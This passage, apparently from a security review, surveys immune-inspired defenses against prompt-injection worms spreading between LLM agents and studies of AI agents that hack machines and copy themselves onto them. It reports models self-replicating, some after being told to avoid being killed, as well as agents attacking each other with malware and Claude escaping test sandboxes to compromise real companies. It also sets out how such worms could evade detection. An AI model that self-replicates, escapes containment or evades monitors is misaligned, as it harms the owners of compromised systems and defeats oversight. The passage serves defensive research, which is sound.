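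An attacker could also target the learning process by sending many harmless requests that resemble the planned attack, until the user gets tired of approving them and marks the blocks as mistakes. The resulting exclusions might then cover the attack. The same gradual retraining worked in principle against LISYS.

The feedback in the tests was also more reliable than a person's would be. For each agent, the benchmark's answer key supplied up to ten labels for successful attacks and ten for false alarms. A real user may take weeks to find out that an agent sent a report to the wrong person, or may never find out, and AgentAntibody makes a new antibody only after someone reports the harm.

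The tests also did not include a spreading infection. Each agent worked separately and had its own library. Sharing antibodies between agents would be natural, since antibodies contain no names or addresses, but they also record what one user allows. An antibody that protects one user's reports could block transfers that another user wants.

### Separating attackers from infected agents

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how bad information spreads through a group of agents. It distinguishes between agents that an attacker controls and infected agents, which started out normal but came to accept a false answer or malicious instruction from the others. If a defense removes only the attackers, the infected agents can still persuade more of the group. After three rounds of conversation, attacks through memory succeeded 11% more often, and attacks through tools 30% more often,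 when the defense dealt only with the attackers than when it dealt with both kinds of agent.

INFA-Guard represents the agents as a network and converts their messages into lists of numbers. For each agent, it uses the latest reply, how much that reply differs from the previous one, and the average of all replies so far. A trained neural network then estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

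The training makes use of the fact that an infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour. It adds a penalty for each agent of

P_inf × (1 − A)² × (1 − B)²,

where P_inf is the agent's estimated probability of infection, A is the highest probability that any neighbour is an attacker, and B is the highest probability that any neighbour is infected. If P_inf is 0.8 but A and B are both 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If A rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to less than 0.01. The network therefore learns to avoid diagnosing an infection where there is no likely source. This is closer to contact tracing than to anything an immune cell does.

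INFA-Guard replaces suspected attackers with copies of a trusted agent and uses a language model to correct the replies of infected agents. With GPT-4o mini, it cut the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds from 67.5% to 2.1% when attacks came through tools, and from 38.3% to 6.1% when they came through memory. It worked less well against misleading arguments about common-sense questions, where the share fell from 59.3% to 23.3%. Without retraining, it also reduced the share in a group of 50 agents from 17.3% to 9.2%.

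Replacing an agent works well in these tests because the agents mostly do the same job. In Lee and Tiwari's data theft attack, one agent reads documents, another manages a database and a third writes code. A copy of the document reader could not do the database manager's work. The designers of 1997 had the same problem with disposable computers. Replacement also doesn't remove an infected document, so the new agent may read it and become infected too.

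Zhou and colleagues point out that INFA-Guard needs labelled training data and at least one round of conversation before it can identify a threat. It could therefore miss an infected agent that sends out private data in its first reply.

### Immune mechanisms and immune names

The Agent-Native Immune System, a design proposed in June 2026, would combine many of these ideas in six layers inside the agent. One layer is a barrier that isolates the agent without relying on a language model's judgement. The proposal describes vaccines that change the model itself as more robust than those that only add text or memories. It mainly contributes definitions and an architecture, not test results.

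Its most useful proposal may be to measure an "Autoimmunity Rate", the rate at which a defense intervenes by mistake. Researchers would have to specify whether this is a share of harmless messages or of alarms. Virtual Donkey flags only 1.5% of harmless messages, but if one message in 1,000 contained a worm, about 94% of its alarms would be false. Neither figure reflects how much harm each mistake does. An unnecessary question to the user is much less harmful than an abandoned task, so researchers should also report how many harmless tasks fail because of these mistakes.

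| System | What it takes from the immune system | Tested on spread between agents? |
|---|---|---|
| False-memory vaccine | Earlier exposure improves the response, but the agent stores no pattern for matching | Yes, among seven agents |
| Cowpox | A harmless version of the infection that protects whoever receives it | Yes |
| AgentAntibody | Approximate matching, memory, refinement after use, and confirmation before it makes a new antibody | No |
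| INFA-Guard | Mainly the vocabulary of infection | Yes, among up to 50 agents, though the attacks spread by persuasion and not by copying a prompt |
| Agent-Native Immune System | Layers, vaccines and continued learning, as a design | No |

Of these defenses, AgentAntibody works most like the immune system, so the lack of a test on a spreading infection is a significant gap. A suitable test would install it on some of the agents in a group like Lee and Tiwari's town, release a prompt that changes its wording as it spreads, and count how many agents become infected before the first antibody exists.

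Isolation, the simplest protection, currently has some of the best results. *AgentWorm* reports that the isolation feature built into the agent system it attacked stopped the infection cycle completely. Like skin, isolation doesn't have to recognise an attack to block it. But a survey of publicly visible configurations found that people rarely switch the feature on, so developers should make it the default.

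## Detecting and stopping AI agents that copy themselves

A self-copying prompt can infect only agents that somebody has already installed, but an AI agent can also act as a worm. It breaks into a computer, installs a copy of its own software and starts the copy, which then looks for another computer. Each copy needs access to a language model. If the worm relied on a company's online model, the company could stop it by closing the account. The worm can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on any computer that is powerful enough, including one the worm has broken into.

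### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm of this kind and released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices, each with at least one planted weakness, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password. The worm examined each machine and put together an attack to suit it. An ordinary worm carries attacks written in advance, so patching a few flaws can stop it.

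The worm's model, released in 2025, fits on a single high-end GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models. Five of the 33 machines counted as having such a GPU. Copies of the worm on the other 28 sent their queries to a machine that could run the model.

| Average over 15 runs | Machines | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Administrator control gained | 23.1 | 70% |
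| New copy of the worm running | 20.4 | 62% |

(Guan and colleagues give 73.8% for the second row, but that is the share of the machines whose weakness the worm had identified.)

Of 954 attempts, 306 (32%) produced a new copy. The most common problem was mistakes in the attack code. The worm still spread because its copies made repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, five would produce at least one new copy about 85% of the time, but on some machines every attempt failed.

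The worm could also use flaws that were not in its model's training data. Three of the machines had flaws published in April and May 2026, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts by looking up the public descriptions.

These infection rates come from a network with no defenses, where no machine ran security software and each could reach all the others. The main runs also used a shared pool of GPUs, so they did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts. The results are good evidence that such a worm can work, but they don't reliably indicate how far one would spread in a company where most machines are patched and someone monitors the network.

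The AI worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. By comparison, Slammer reached 90% of its vulnerable machines in ten minutes. At first, the AI worm also spread roughly linearly, infecting about three new machines a day instead of doubling at regular intervals.

### How well models copy themselves

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software that runs it. Guan and colleagues gave their worm special tools for this step, while other researchers have measured what models can do with less help.

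Early tests gave the model access to a second machine. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan's group at Fudan University tested 32 models this way or with similar prompting, and that 11 copied themselves after instructions such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues still found significant obstacles to sustained copying in *SOCK* (2025), including models losing track of earlier information.

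By May 2026, models could also do the break-in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server through a flaw in its website, find login details, and install a working model there. The last column below includes runs in which the model refused, which their published rates leave out.

| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
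|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 33% | 27% |

The middle column is probably more relevant to a worm built on purpose, since an attacker with an open-weight model can reword the request or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen because they have no access to their own weights. Their results measure how well they can break in and install a model, not whether they can escape from the company that runs them.

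In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with nobody intervening after the first prompt. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defenses. In a larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B, first-generation copies succeeded in only 9% of attempts. Kephart's epidemic threshold implies that each copy would have to make more than 11 attempts, on average, for the infection to grow, which is a small obstacle if nobody notices the failures.

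Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a worm could run without powerful computers. At Anthropic, they split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model generated only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 34,000 a day. If breaking into one device took 300 queries with 300-token answers, the boxes would need almost three days per device. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect such an infection to take days to double, but warn that it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

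Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the larger GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman report that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also do this. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not combine them. They did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. The first generation set up a working model 45% of the time, and the best later generation did so 84% of the time. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

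Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers had told the models to spread and left the target machines open to anyone who connected. These are fair objections to any claim that a TV-box worm is ready. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman made much the same concession, calling the results an upper bound. Kurtzer's point weakens the forecast less, because many cheap devices are sold with poor security.

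All these tests measure whether a model can copy itself when told to, not whether it would choose to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which over half the models tested, given access to a computer cluster, tried to replicate under operational pressure. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic test in which three Claude agents had to rewrite the same program in different languages and attacked one another with self-replicating malware. Such malware can be ordinary code that doesn't contain the model.

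The closest documented case outside a laboratory involved break-ins rather than self-copying. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (July 2026) reported that Claude reached the open internet during security tests and compromised three real organizations. One model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before its removal.

### What is hard to hide

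On a programmer's computer, an AI worm may look much like a legitimate agent. Both search files, install software and connect to other machines. The system-call detector that flagged 58 of 60 ordinary agent runs would not help tell them apart. But a worm also spreads to machines with narrow jobs, such as printers and television boxes, which don't normally try passwords on a file server or write programs. Normal behavior on these machines is stable enough to learn, so they are the best places for an anomaly detector.

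An AI worm also has needs that an ordinary worm lacks.

| Trait | Why it stands out | How a worm might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Large model file | A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes, or 14 if compressed to four bits per weight | Download it from a public site, or use a model on another machine |
| Heavy computation | A GPU stays busy, or a small device runs out of memory | Choose machines that already run AI models |
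| Queries to another machine | Copies without a GPU may send hundreds for each target | Encrypt them and make them resemble web traffic |
| Searching and logging in | One machine contacts many others and reuses passwords | Work slowly and imitate an administrator |

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would attract attention. That is a good argument about the largest models, but it is weaker for a compressed 14-gigabyte file, which crosses a fast office network in about two minutes. In tests by Air and colleagues, some agents, without being told to, downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public site that many programmers use.

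A worm can use a smaller model, but a smaller model will make more mistakes. Saxton ran a 768-megabyte model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices to control. The model issued a command to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A file that size is easy to overlook, but a model that makes this kind of error would probably have trouble breaking into a server.

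Guan and colleagues' worm left consistent traces. It connected back to its controllers on unusual ports, added its own login keys to captured machines, and reused stolen passwords. A detector could look for any of these, but the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. They warn that a future attacker could direct the same model to delete logs or imitate normal traffic.

Requiring two of these traits should work better than relying on one. Many companies have busy GPUs, and administrators often add login keys. A large model file on a machine where nobody requested one, followed by a new login key, is much more suspicious. Some legitimate agents will still do both, so the second signal could be a record of who authorized the installation.

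Decoys, such as a fake password left in a file, may be better still. An administrator can set an alarm to go off if anyone tries the password. No legitimate program would use it, so false alarms should be very rare, which largely avoids Axelsson's base-rate problem. Guan and colleagues' worm collected passwords and shared them among its copies, so it would probably have tried the fake one, though the researchers did not test this. A more careful model might learn to avoid passwords that are too easy to find.

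### Signatures, delays and remedies

A signature of one attack is little use if the worm writes a different attack for the next machine, but parts of the worm may stay the same. In the four-computer demonstration, every copy started with the same prompt. The model file can also be identical on every machine that runs it, so defenders could find all of those machines with one checksum. Because many people use open-weight models legitimately, a match shows only that the model is present, which is useful on a payroll server but not on a researcher's workstation. An attacker can also change the checksum by altering a few weights, and Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its own code to get around security controls.

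HP's virus throttle would hardly affect this worm. The throttle allows one new address a second, so a copy could contact the other 32 machines in just over half a minute, whereas the worm took days to break into them. A defense could instead restrict the worm's access to a model. On Guan and colleagues' network, isolating the five GPU machines and blocking model servers outside the network should stop the copies on the other 28 machines from planning anything. All of this would have to happen at once, because the worm redirects its queries when one server disappears. A false alarm would interrupt the company's own AI work, but an administrator could quickly lift the restrictions. The TV-box experiment suggests that a worm might eventually get around them by combining small machines to run a model, though very slowly.

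The worm's slowness also gives people time to check an alarm. LISYS gave its operator a day to reply, which would be too long against Slammer, but this worm might infect only about three more machines in that time. Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models and hardware get faster.

Cleaning up after a self-copying AI agent is harder than cleaning up after an ordinary worm, because each patch closes only one route and surviving copies can attack a cleaned machine again. Defenders would have to clean machines faster than the agent captures them and repair each machine's weakness at the same time. Some remedies cover many machines at once. For instance, replacing every password and login key shuts out all the copies that depend on stolen ones, though it doesn't repair software flaws.

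Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find weaknesses and patch them. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark imagines defensive agents that people release onto the internet as "white blood cells". Somebody released a similar defense in 2003, the Welchia worm. It removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch, but its traffic disrupted many networks. A defensive agent that stays on its owner's machines, and asks before changing anything important, would avoid the worst of this disruption. It would still add to the repair backlog if it found flaws faster than people could fix them.

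### Is the immune system a good model?

David Ackley and Stephanie Forrest argue that computers should imitate the way living things survive damage. A body spreads its defenses throughout its tissues, keeps many cells that can do the same job, and keeps working after losing some of them. Guan and colleagues' AI worm strengthens this argument because it has the same properties. It had no center to attack, its copies retried tasks that other copies had failed, and the survivors took over the work of any copy that disappeared. Unlike the worm, a defense that depends on one laboratory or one vendor's update service has a single point of failure.

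One of two objections Somayaji raised in 2007 is that living things are bad at keeping information secret. People give away their genome whenever they lose a hair, and it rarely hurts them. But a company has to keep its customers' records secret. If a worm copies them in the first hour, a defense that clears the infection a week later has failed to prevent the harm the company cares about most.

The reply is that an immune-style defense can keep the machines running while encryption and limits on outgoing data protect secrets. This is reasonable, but the analogy then covers only part of security, and for many organizations the less important part.

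Somayaji's other objection is that computers are not made of billions of disposable parts, and nobody likes losing a program or a machine. This has become less true since 2007. Operators of cloud services routinely delete a server and build a new one from a stored copy in minutes, keeping the data elsewhere. Such a server is almost as expendable as a cell, unlike a laptop with unsaved work or a hospital scanner. But if the stored copy contains the old flaw, the new server will be just as easy to infect.

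A bigger difference between microbes and AI worms is how they adapt. A microbe's mutations are random. Most make no difference or do harm, and natural selection preserves the few that help. An AI worm can read an error message, work out why an attack failed and tell the other copies. The body's strategy of making detectors at random works partly because a microbe can't find out which detectors a particular body has, whereas an AI worm might find and read the list of detectors.

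Planning does not help an AI worm overcome every kind of randomness. A model that reasons well is no better than a simple program at guessing 40 truly random bits, although it may be better at finding a flaw that reveals them. Planning also makes the worm depend on what it reads, so a fake password might fool it, and defenders could plant prompt injections in files for it to find. Random variation is also powerful given enough generations, and the body has survived microbes that evolve this way without being able to predict the next one.

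Communication may be the hardest part of the analogy to carry over. Somayaji notes that microbes can weaken or block an immune response by producing the same chemicals that immune cells use to coordinate. An AI worm could similarly write convincing warnings about harmless machines, or tell administrators that an alarm was a mistake. Vigilante's alerts solve this problem for some software flaws because each recipient can test them, but no similar test can prove that somebody has stolen a password.

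These arguments favor copying only some features of the immune system to defend against an AI worm. It makes sense to use distributed sensors and replaceable servers, but not random detectors that the worm can read or warnings that machines accept without proof.

### Patching, network separation and access limits

Ordinary security measures are probably the most useful defense against Guan and colleagues' worm, because they don't depend on recognizing it. The worm relied on published flaws, weak settings and stolen passwords. Anthropic similarly attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to publicly known flaws that only some owners have patched. Patching works, but slowly, because each fix helps only machines with that flaw. The worm successfully exploited flaws published a few weeks earlier, so owners can't count on having months to install a fix, as they had before WannaCry in 2017.

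Dividing a network into separate parts can protect many machines without repairing any of them. Suppose an administrator splits the 33 machines into three groups of 11, with no connections between groups. A worm that starts in one group and infects 62% of it captures about seven machines instead of 20. To get the same result by patching alone, the administrator would have to secure 22 machines, perhaps with 22 different fixes. Real networks need some connections between groups, and a shared login server or backup system could let the worm through. Guan and colleagues recommend separation, but they ran all their tests on an undivided network, so the real effect of separation is unknown.

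Access limits restrict what the worm can do with a captured machine or password. In a zero-trust network, a machine gets no privileges from being inside the network and has to show that it has permission for each request. A password stolen from a printer then gives access only to what the printer needs. These limits also restrict an ordinary AI agent that makes a mistake, so they are worth having even without a worm. The limits are inconvenient, and administrators who tire of them tend to grant permissions that are too broad.

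Home devices are harder to protect because most have no administrator to patch them or divide the network. Owners may not notice a television box running slowly, and some manufacturers never release updates. The cheapest protection is for manufacturers to require a password on maintenance connections or switch them off before sale. In Anthropic's test, the worm used a connection that was switched on and required no password.
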